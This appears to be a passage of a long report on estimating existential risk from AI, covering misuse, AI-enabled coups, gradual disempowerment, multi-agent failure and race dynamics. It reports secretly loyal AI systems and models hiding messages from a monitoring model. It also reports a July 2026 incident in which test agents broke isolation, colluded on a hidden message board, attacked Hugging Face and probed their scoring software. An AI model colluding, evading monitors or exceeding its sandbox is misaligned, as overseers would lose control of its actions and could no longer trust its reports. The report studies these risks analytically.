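Developers can produce newer evidence by testing their own models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that leading companies' safety frameworks generally include assessments of dangerous capabilities, and that help with biological and other weapons is one of the areas they agree on. These assessments can be much faster than a trial. Hong and colleagues published their trial six months after its last laboratory session. If a company finds that a model has crossed one of its thresholds, that is a reason to raise $s_1$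 for the kind of attacker the threshold describes, but it doesn't show by how much. A model that hasn't crossed the threshold may give no help or may fall just short of it. Neither finding is evidence of how many people would attempt an attack or how far a disease would spread.

### Why the last step makes misuse look small

RAND, an American research institute that works on security, studied in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by examining nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

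Vermeer's team found that extinction would be very hard to cause. They thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear weapon in the world. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat only if the attacker could also reach communities that isolated themselves. They also found that altering the climate could make the planet uninhabitable, though this would require industry on a huge scale and years of secrecy.

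The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human support, because it would have to go on killing after society collapsed

A terrorist group could supply the first but would struggle with the last. Its members would be as vulnerable as everyone else, and after a collapse they would have no supplies, transport or communications to hunt down the survivors. This is the best argument for counting misuse as a small existential risk, even if AI makes mass killing much easier.

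The lone-attacker model supports the same conclusion. If an average epidemic kills 1.4 million people, the chance that one kills all 8 billion can't be more than about 1 in 5,700, because that chance alone would account for the whole average. But a model built partly from historical cases may leave out the worst outcomes, and then both the average and the limit would be too low.

Others give the last step a much higher probability. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts in the institute's 2022 tournament thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Yet the specialists' median forecasts for engineered pathogens were 3% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and 1% for extinction. This suggests that they expected about a third of such disasters to end in extinction, although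 dividing medians gives only a rough answer.

The table shows how much this matters. Suppose that in every year from 2026 to 2070, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Over those 45 years, that comes to 0.54 extra epidemics.

| Chance that such an epidemic becomes an existential catastrophe | Risk added by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.01% |
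| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | About 5% |

The last row equals Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI, and the first is 1/500 of that. An estimator who accepts the specialists' one-third for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity still needs the chance that an epidemic that has killed 100,000 people goes on to kill eight thousand times as many. If that chance is 1 in 100, the combined chance is 1 in 300, and the risk added by 2070 is about 0.2%.

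These figures could be too low because they cover only epidemics, and people could misuse AI in other ways, such as cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. RAND's argument is also limited to extinction. Vermeer says his team was interested only in "a complete wipeout of our species", but an existential catastrophe could also be a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A few thousand survivors might save the species without ever rebuilding an industrial society. On the other hand, the constant 1.2 points could be too high, because governments and companies might adopt the safeguards that the experts expected to remove most of the increase.

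In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory criticised the RAND study on different grounds, arguing that a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The Rotterdam figure excludes deaths from fighting elsewhere in the country, so it understates the death toll of the conquest, but the general point holds.

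A commenter replied that this moved the goalposts, because RAND had chosen to study methods of extinction. The Observatory's objection still matters for a total risk estimate. It applies little to terrorists, who have no means of governing the survivors, but fully to people who want to rule.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to run the ministries, and any of them could refuse or leak the plan. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

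Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They call the threat "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Most respondents at the Summit on Existential Security wanted more resources for preventing it, which suggests they also consider it neglected.

They compare the threat with takeover by AI. In the usual story about misalignment, humanity develops a misaligned superhuman AI that seeks power and seizes it for itself. In theirs, a small group controls the superhuman AI, which seizes power for the group. The two stories differ only in who ends up in control, which fits Belfield's observation about Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power.

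Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Heads of government, generals or company bosses might replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally, instead of serving the institution or the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to a system's training might give it a hidden loyalty to them. If the system then passed its tests, a government might use it throughout the armed forces without knowing whom it served.
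- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have sole use of the most capable systems for planning, cyberattacks or weapons development, so nobody else could match them.

These protections are useful to an estimator because they can be checked from outside. Outsiders can find out whether a country's military AI has to refuse unlawful orders, whether independent auditors can inspect how a company trains its models, and how many people can use the most powerful version of those models. An estimator who found strong protections in all three areas would have good reason to lower their estimate.

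#### Historical base rates

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, begins with how to stage a coup without AI, and an estimate can also begin with coups of that kind. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, political scientists who compile a widely used dataset of coups, counted 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded, or nearly four a year. More than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and 2.6% were in Europe.

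The answer therefore depends on which event the estimator means. A successful coup somewhere in the next few years is almost certain. Successful coups in rich countries with leading AI companies have been much rarer. None of the 227 successful coups gave a group permanent control of the world, so the record gives no direct frequency for an existential catastrophe.

The historical rate of coups in rich democracies may also be a poor guide to the future. Coups are rare there partly because they need the cooperation of many people, which AI could make unnecessary. It is reasonable to start with the historical rate and raise it according to how much of the work of soldiers, police and officials AI will probably have taken over by the end of the forecast period. Someone who expects armies to still consist mostly of people in 2040 would raise it only a little for the years before then.

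#### Objections

If several governments and companies have similar AI systems, a group that tries to seize power will face opponents with much the same advantages, which is why exclusive access matters so much. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, draws a more worrying conclusion from the spread of AI. It predicts that similar cyberattack abilities will reach other companies and eventually openly available models, which would reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption at an opportune moment. Both arguments can be right. Widespread AI could make it easier to paralyse a government for a week but harder for one group to rule for ever, because its rivals could disrupt its rule in the same way. An estimate of the total risk of existential catastrophe depends mainly on the chance of permanent rule.

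It is also unclear whether an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent. Dictatorships can end when the dictator dies, a revolt succeeds, or a foreign army invades. AI could weaken the first two threats, because AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after his death and monitor everyone who might rebel. The threat of invasion would be much harder to remove unless the regime controlled the whole world or could deter every other power.

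A human dictator might also leave humanity with a better future than a misaligned AI system would, because the dictator would presumably want some people to exist and might care about their welfare. An estimator could therefore defend a lower figure for human rulers than Garfinkel's 75% for disempowerment by AI. But a ruler who needed no one's labour or consent would have less reason than past dictators to treat people well.

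Finally, the estimate for misaligned AI might already include part of this risk. If a human group has seized power, AI can't also have seized it for itself, unless the AI systems later turn on the group. Suppose AI would take over in 20% of worlds if no people attempted a coup, and human coups succeed in 10%. If these coups are spread evenly over all the worlds, 2 of the 10 percentage points fall in worlds where AI would otherwise have taken over, so the combined risk is 28%. If every coup happens in a world where AI wouldn't have taken over, the combined risk is 30%.

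A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought the second case was closer to the truth. People who attempt an AI-enabled coup have to trust AI systems with the seizure of power and can't easily use other people to control those systems, so the attempt could help misaligned systems take over. If so, adding the two estimates would overstate the total very little, and might understate it.

### Why Carlsmith's product leaves out both routes

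This table shows what happens to each of Carlsmith's six premises in a typical case of misuse and in a human takeover.

| Carlsmith's premise | Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | A small group uses AI to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems that plan and understand power are feasible | Not needed, since a system that only answers questions might be enough | Probably true |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Not needed | Probably true |
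| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | Makes little difference | May be false, which would help the group |
| Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | False, because the system does what the terrorists ask | False, because the group intends the seizure of power |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | False | False, because people are in control of the AI |
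| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Never reached | Never reached |

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires the power-seeking to be unintended, so deliberate misuse and seizure of power by people add nothing to his estimate, however much damage they do. He gives a 35% chance that his first premise is false and nobody can build the systems he had in mind, but misuse could cause a catastrophe even then.

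His numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much human takeover could add. Subtracting his 5.4% for disempowerment by AI from the 52% for his first two premises leaves 46.6% for worlds in which people probably have powerful AI and have not lost control of it. If a small group had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of taking over permanently in those worlds, human takeover would add about 2.3 percentage points to his 5.1%.

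Garfinkel's probabilities for the same premises leave about 23.5%. The same assumption would add 1.2 percentage points to his estimate, about three times the 0.4% he gave to Carlsmith's whole chain.

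## Estimating gradual disempowerment and failures among many AI systems

Gradual disempowerment and most failures among many AI systems can happen without anyone choosing them, so an estimator can't start by counting the people with a motive, as they could for misuse by terrorists or would-be dictators. Gradual disempowerment also has no obvious date, which makes it awkward to fit into a forecast that covers a fixed period.

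### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his colleagues made the best-known case for gradual disempowerment in January 2025. Their argument has five steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures have served ordinary people partly because they needed them. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people passed them on.
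2. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more and more of this work, including management, administration and the making of news and films.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles lose out to rivals that replace them.
4. Once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to look after them. A government that lives off taxes on automated companies has less to fear from a general strike than one that lives off taxes on wages.
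5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, until people no longer have the means to reverse them.

The fifth step turns an economic problem into a possible existential catastrophe. Suppose automated companies earn most of a country's income. They can pay for lobbying, and for films and news that make further automation seem normal. The government then drops its rules requiring human managers, and the companies grow even faster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that Kulveit's team thinks this leads to a state bureaucracy that AI runs effectively but in which citizens no longer participate democratically.

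Much depends on the argument's first step. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, quotes it in its strong form, that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". History gives this some support. Introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, who defends the argument, Robert Wiblin notes that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But that is one correlation, and much else changed in the same period. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. Pensioners vote and have children who work, so they aren't a clean counterexample, but they show that "only" is probably too strong.

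People might also keep their influence through ownership. A retired couple can live well on savings even if nobody needs their work, and perhaps all of humanity could live that way on shares in automated companies. Duvenaud replies that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet became figureheads who captured little of the new wealth. This comparison is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would live badly, since Europe's remaining monarchs live very comfortably. Humanity living comfortably with no say over its future would still be an existential catastrophe on the definition used here, although an estimator might think that outcome less likely to be as bad as extinction.

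Chin models a harsher version, in which AI takes so many jobs that people can't afford to survive. He points out that this would be hard to stop at the source, because the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want. Any remedy would have to come later, in how society uses AI and provides for people who lose their incomes. His version requires that people who lose their wages also lose basic necessities, which wouldn't happen in a country that taxed the companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit's version is harder to prevent with such payments, because it concerns whether people could still make the government keep paying.

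### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano described something similar, in two parts, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't look like a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise.

In the first, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure. For example, a police force could use AI to lower the number of reported crimes while doing little about the fear of crime, which it can't count. If the same thing happened in companies, schools and ministries, society would increasingly pursue whatever is easy to measure, and people would slowly lose the ability to change its course. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

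In the second part of Christiano's essay, training produces influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, much as competition does in an economy or an ecosystem. These patterns can come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. This part is closer to Carlsmith's route, so an estimator who treats the whole essay as gradual disempowerment will count some misaligned power-seeking twice.

In 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed the idea of accumulative AI risk. She contrasts it with "decisive" risk, where one abrupt event does the damage. In her account, many less severe harms from AI wear down economic and political systems until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and rights violations.

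Estimates of Kulveit's route depend on how far AI replaces human work, while estimates of her accumulative risk depend on how often large shocks arrive and how well society can absorb them. Her route could happen even if most people still had jobs.

### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The main objection is that well-aligned AI systems would help people notice the problem and fix it. If everyone had an assistant that was smarter than any human adviser and truly on their side, it would presumably warn them that they were losing control of their government and help them respond.

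A commenter on Andrew Critch's *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) gave a good reason to think AI could help people avoid a slow route to extinction. Most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, but they don't agree that they are heading towards it or on what to do. AI could help them reach both agreements faster. A slow route also leaves years to use that help, whereas a sudden takeover might leave none.

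The first of three replies is that a warning doesn't remove the incentive. An AI adviser could truthfully tell the head of an airline that if every company replaced its staff with AI, people would eventually lose their political power. It would also have to tell her that if her airline alone refused, it would go bankrupt and the others would carry on. Her best choice is to automate, and the same goes for every other company. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* emphasises that, at every level, those who hand more over to AI win at the expense of those who don't.

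The second reply is that an aligned system is aligned with somebody in particular. The airline's system serves the airline, and its pilots' assistants serve the pilots. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. If the airline can also afford better systems than the pilots, having assistants on both sides might widen the gap between them.

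The third reply is that people may act on a warning too late. Workers can threaten to strike only while their employer needs them. If they wait until most of the work has gone, they will have little left to bargain with, even if they understand their position perfectly.

These replies show that alignment alone isn't enough, as Kulveit and his colleagues claim, but not that disempowerment is likely. Governments have sometimes solved problems of this kind by imposing rules on every company at once, as they did with safety and child labour. Hammond and colleagues note that AI could help with this by searching for agreements that people would miss and monitoring whether everyone keeps them. The main question is whether governments could reach an agreement that covers foreign competitors before becoming dependent on automated industries.

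#### The missing resistance

Jedlička raises a different objection, that the feedback loops in both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios all make the danger worse. He thinks that people would resist and that a realistic scenario needs loops that slow AI down or turn it back. He criticises another model, in which AI improves itself to superhuman levels, for assuming that only limited resources get in its way.

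People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, Jedlička argues, people who expect AI to take away their influence may organise against it long before it does. Strikes, bans and new political parties could interrupt a smooth decline in human influence.

His main historical example supports only part of this. He describes how weapons changed warfare and how governments, companies and scientists in turn shaped the weapons. This is a good argument against the idea that technology develops by itself. But the feedback he describes after the Manhattan Project was mostly reinforcing, since the project's success brought more money for military research, and people who could have stopped largely chose to continue.

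Jedlička still expects that the prospect of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, including major social conflict. An estimator who accepts his argument should therefore lower the probability of gradual disempowerment and add some of the difference to routes that involve conflict.

### Failures among many AI systems

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three kinds, based on the systems' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict happens when systems with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as competitors agreeing to raise prices.

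#### Miscoordination

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another copy on Indian rules. The first learned to pull over to the right and the second to the left. When the two drove together in 40 simulated scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 (77.5%), compared with two (5%) for models without this training.

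Each model did what it was trained to do, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers chose two rules that were bound to clash, and one message between the cars would have solved the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except in split-second decisions. Miscoordination could matter more while AI is still fairly weak than in 2070.

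#### Conflict

For conflict, they cite an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues gave groups of AI agents a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. Each agent gains by catching more, but if they all do, the fish die out. Of 15 language models, even the best kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. When one agent starts taking too much, others often respond by taking more.

Hammond and colleagues also describe war games in which language models played national leaders and tended to escalate, a danger that belongs with races and crises between states. The fishing result bears more directly on the economy. It suggests that agents competing on their owners' behalf could use up a shared resource that everybody needs. But real fisheries have quotas, inspectors and fines, and the models in the experiment are now several generations old.

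Better models won't necessarily solve this. Hammond and colleagues point out that conflict comes from the incentives, and that the outcomes of both conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable. For example, agents competing for fish in a shared lake empty it sooner if they are better at fishing.

#### Collusion

After many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with only two competing stations and by 9% across all places with more than one. This strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to avoid competing, possibly without anyone telling them to. This harm is far from catastrophic, but the case shows that simple systems can collude without secret messages.

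More advanced systems might hide their cooperation. In a study by Motwani and colleagues, one language model had to send another a secret inside ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched for it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, against 18% for the older GPT-3.5. This trend is worrying because using one AI system to supervise another fails if the two cooperate. However, the researchers instructed the models to hide the message, so the result is evidence that they can do it but little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted.

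### The July 2026 incident

Evidence of unprompted cooperation came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

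The isolation failed, and the agents organised a joint effort over several days. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory game would give that large groups of agents can cooperate in ways their developer doesn't want. It is also a reason to test systems in groups, since a developer could not have observed any of this by examining one agent alone.

The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to work out how the test's scoring software worked, so the incident doesn't show that they wanted lasting power. All the agents came from one developer, which makes the incident weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate. About 500 agents on the board did not join in, and one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this will happen. The investigation was also short, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed,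 so the written record isn't fully reliable.

A forecaster should therefore raise their probability that agents will cooperate against instructions. Their probability that such cooperation would grow into a permanent loss of control should change much less, because nothing like that happened.

### Companies run by AI

Many systems could also cause a catastrophe through ordinary competition, as the automated companies do in Critch and Russell's "production web". In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gives a 50% chance to a future of this kind, in which people gradually hand control of the Earth to AI after the first AGI systems are built, and then die out through pollution, resource exhaustion, war or some combination of these. He gives a separate 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result.

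Critch expects companies to automate one industry after another until the automated industries can meet all of each other's needs. Mines would supply factories that build machines for the mines. At that point the economy could grow without human workers or customers, and nothing in it would depend on clean air or farmland. He calls this industrial dehumanisation.

The two figures add up to 85% because Critch defined them not to overlap. If humanity loses control of an early system and that system then builds an economy without people, he counts the result under the 35%. The 50% covers only worlds where that first loss of control never happens. Other estimators could rank their headings in advance in the same way, even if they think his numbers are far too high.

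A commenter doubted that the 50% was needed. They argued that machines powerful enough to run a whole economy could presumably also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on someone's orders, so a slow decline would rarely have time to finish. Critch agreed that sudden loss of control was the likelier cause of any extinction complete by 2035. He thinks the slow route mainly accounts for deaths after 2040.

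Critch hopes to prevent it by strengthening industries such as healthcare, which have to care for people because people are their customers. Another commenter replied that machines can grow much faster than people, so any industry devoted to humans would soon be tiny by comparison. A small industry can still have political influence, as farming does in many rich countries, but farmers vote and their governments depend on voters. Critch accepts that humans must keep some economic or political power to survive, so his remedy works only if Kulveit's fourth step has not already happened.

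### Which versions Carlsmith's estimate counts

Most of these stories do not satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise, because no system in them seeks power in unintended ways. But some versions satisfy all six premises, and his 5% estimate already includes those.

| Version | First premise it clearly fails | Already in the 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient systems replace people until institutions stop serving them | Fourth | No |
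| Many moderate harms from AI weaken society until a shock destroys it | Fourth, unless the systems seek power | Usually not |
| Systems that seek influence spread through the economy and slowly take over | None | Yes |
| Systems with the same goal misunderstand one another and cause a disaster | Fourth | No |
| Obedient systems fight on behalf of rival owners and ruin the world | Fourth | No |
| Systems secretly cooperate to take power from their operators | None | Yes |
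| Automated companies compete until people can't survive | Fourth, if each obeys its owners | It depends |

The last row is hard to classify because "unintended" could refer to each system's behaviour or to the overall result. A system that wins market share for a company is doing what the owners intended, but none of the owners intended to leave humanity without food. Carlsmith's premise is about the systems' behaviour, so the natural reading excludes this case. It would count if the owners later tried to stop and the systems prevented them.

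If well-behaved systems are easy to build, Carlsmith's third premise fails and his argument stops there, but companies would have fewer reasons to hesitate before replacing their staff. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the probability of misaligned power-seeking while raising the probability of gradual disempowerment. It might still lower the total risk, since aligned systems would give people better advice.

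The sixth premise applies to gradual disempowerment whichever systems cause it. But Carlsmith chose his 95% and Garfinkel his 75% with AI systems that had seized power in mind. If obedient systems still provided for everyone, even Garfinkel's figure might be too high.

### Turning a slow route into a number

As for other routes, an estimator can begin with a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI replaces most human work by 2100. If it does, there is a 50% chance that institutions stop serving human interests, and if they do, a 50% chance that people never reverse it. The product is 20%. These inputs are invented, but the chain shows which step each argument affects. Someone persuaded by Jedlička that people would resist strongly might lower the last figure from 50% to 10%, which reduces the product to 4%.

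This gives a probability by 2100 and nothing about when within that period the loss would happen. To compare it with an estimate that has a different horizon, it helps to use a yearly rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If the rate $r$ stays the same, the probability that it happens within $n$ years is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.3% a year from the end of 2026, the chance of avoiding one for the 44 years to the end of 2070 is 0.997^44, or 87.6%, which leaves a 12.4% chance of catastrophe. By the end of 2100, after 74 years, the chance of catastrophe is 19.9%, almost the same as the 20% from the chain. Multiplying 0.3% by 74 would give 22.2%, which is too high because a permanent catastrophe can happen only once.

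A forecast leaves out any risk after its end date. At this rate, a forecast that stops at the end of 2036 would include a 3.0% risk, about a seventh of the total up to 2100. Carlsmith's horizon of 2070 would include just over three-fifths of that total.

Assuming a constant rate is convenient but probably wrong for these routes. Society needs time to hand over its work to AI systems, so the risk of gradual disempowerment might be close to zero for decades and then climb. The risk of miscoordination could instead start higher and fall if AI systems learn to communicate better. The table compares three patterns, using invented rates.

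| Pattern | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% every year from the end of 2026 | 3.0% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 19.9% |
| Nothing until the end of 2050, then 0.6% a year | 0% | 0% | 11.3% | 26.0% |
| 1% a year until the end of 2040, then nothing | 9.6% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

Three forecasters with these views would give nearly the same probability for 2070 but very different ones for the next ten years. The forecaster with the lowest estimate for 2050 would have the highest for 2100. Anyone who publishes a probability for a slow route should therefore give it for at least two dates.

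#### Where a yearly rate could come from

Humanity has never lost its influence to machines, so the rate has to be estimated from its parts. For accumulative risk, these are how often shocks happen and how well society recovers from them. If a worldwide shock as severe as a great depression or a bad pandemic has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a society weakened by AI has a 3% chance of never recovering from one, the yearly rate is 0.3%. Both figures can change over time. The first can be based partly on history, but the second is a guess, because civilisation has recovered from every shock so far.

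For Kulveit's route, the estimator could start with a low rate and raise it as people lose leverage. Some signs of that loss are measurable, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from them. A falling wage share wouldn't prove that people were losing political power, but it would be a reason to raise the estimate if governments also stopped responding to voters.

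The chance that many AI systems fail together depends heavily on how similar they are. Suppose ten countries each run their power grid on AI, and each system has a 1% chance per year of failing disastrously. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten countries use copies of one model, and every failure comes from a flaw they share, the chance is 1%. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the dangers of connected AI systems, and point out that developers can easily make millions of copies of the same system. An estimator who multiplies the separate failure rates without checking who made the systems could be wrong by a factor of a billion billion.

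#### What counts as the date

A slow catastrophe could be dated to when people can no longer prevent it or to when its effects are complete. Critch gives both dates. He puts 28 of his 35 percentage points on a fatal loss of control between 2024 and 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He puts 40 of his 50 points for the gradual route on a point of no return between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

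Critch's probability of extinction by 2040 is therefore at least 28% if extinction is dated by the deaths, and at least 68% if it is dated by the point of no return. The lower figure leaves out most of the gradual route, even though he thinks nobody could stop it by then. The point of no return is usually the better date for deciding what to do, because after it passes it is too late to act. But it might pass unnoticed, so two people looking back on the same events could date it decades apart.

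His figures also imply a yearly rate. If 35% of worlds have already ended in sudden loss of control, the 40 percentage points are about 62% of the remaining 65%. At a constant rate over ten years, that is roughly 9% a year, thirty times the 0.3% in the example.

#### The numbers that exist

Critch's 50% is one of very few published probabilities for anything like gradual disempowerment alone. It is one researcher's judgement and covers only the cases that end in extinction. A commenter on his post agreed that slow decline might be as dangerous as an early loss of control, but gave lower probabilities. Kulveit's team and Kasirzadeh do not seem to have published a probability, and Jedlička says only that such scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described.

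No one seems to have published a probability of existential catastrophe from multi-agent failure, or a yearly rate for either that route or gradual disempowerment. Hammond and colleagues deliberately focus on real and experimental cases at a modest scale, so their evidence is about mechanisms. The 0.3% yearly rate used here only illustrates the method, and quoting it as a finding would be a mistake.

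Even reports about losing control of AI can leave these routes out. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, classified loss-of-control scenarios by how many people they harm and how hard they are to stop. They excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, and they gave no probability for any scenario. The exclusion may have suited their purpose of helping officials prepare for specific events. But anyone who estimated the total risk from their list of scenarios would in effect give gradual disempowerment a probability of zero.

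## Estimating structural risk and interactions between routes

Gradual disempowerment would itself be a catastrophe, so an estimator can give it a probability. But structural risk usually works through some other event. AI might make a nuclear war more likely, or competition might push a company to release a dangerous system too early. The estimator has to work out how much AI, or the race to build it, changes the probability of that event.

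### Structural risk as a change in probability

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Europe's railways before the First World War as an example. Moving an army by train depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start the war and make it so large, although others dispute it. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

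For an estimator, this means comparing two worlds. If $p_1$ is the probability of a war with AI, $p_0$ is its probability without AI, and $e$ is the chance that such a war becomes an existential catastrophe, the risk that AI adds is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times e$$

Toby Ord uses the closely related idea of a risk factor, which may be unable to destroy humanity's future by itself but makes other dangers worse. He measures one by asking how much total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guesses that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. His total is 1 in 6, so the war factor accounts for about 1 in 60. For climate change, his guess is between 0.1% and 1%.

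Ord points out that risk factors overlap, so their sizes need not add up to the total risk. Suppose 3% of the risk comes from worlds in which a war and a reckless AI race together cause a catastrophe that neither would have caused alone. Abolishing either war or the race would remove the whole 3%, and abolishing both would still remove only 3%.

For a similar reason, Ord's 1 in 60 shouldn't be added to his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. That 1 in 10 presumably already includes some worlds in which the threat of war made people careless. If a structural cause contributes to a route that the estimator has already counted, the estimator should change the inputs for that route. The cause needs a separate estimate only if it leads to a catastrophe that no other estimate includes.

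### Competition that lowers spending on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of an AI race, which a journal published in 2016. It makes these assumptions:

- There are $n$ teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
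- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. Here $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

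$\mu$ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. At $\mu = 1$, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, would tie with the least capable team possible, taking none.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same $s$ and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ to it, because it replaces a rival's possible success with its own. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Cutting safety stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

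$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The probability of disaster is therefore $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. The table gives the results of their formulas for $\mu = 1$.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
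| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer in this model. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

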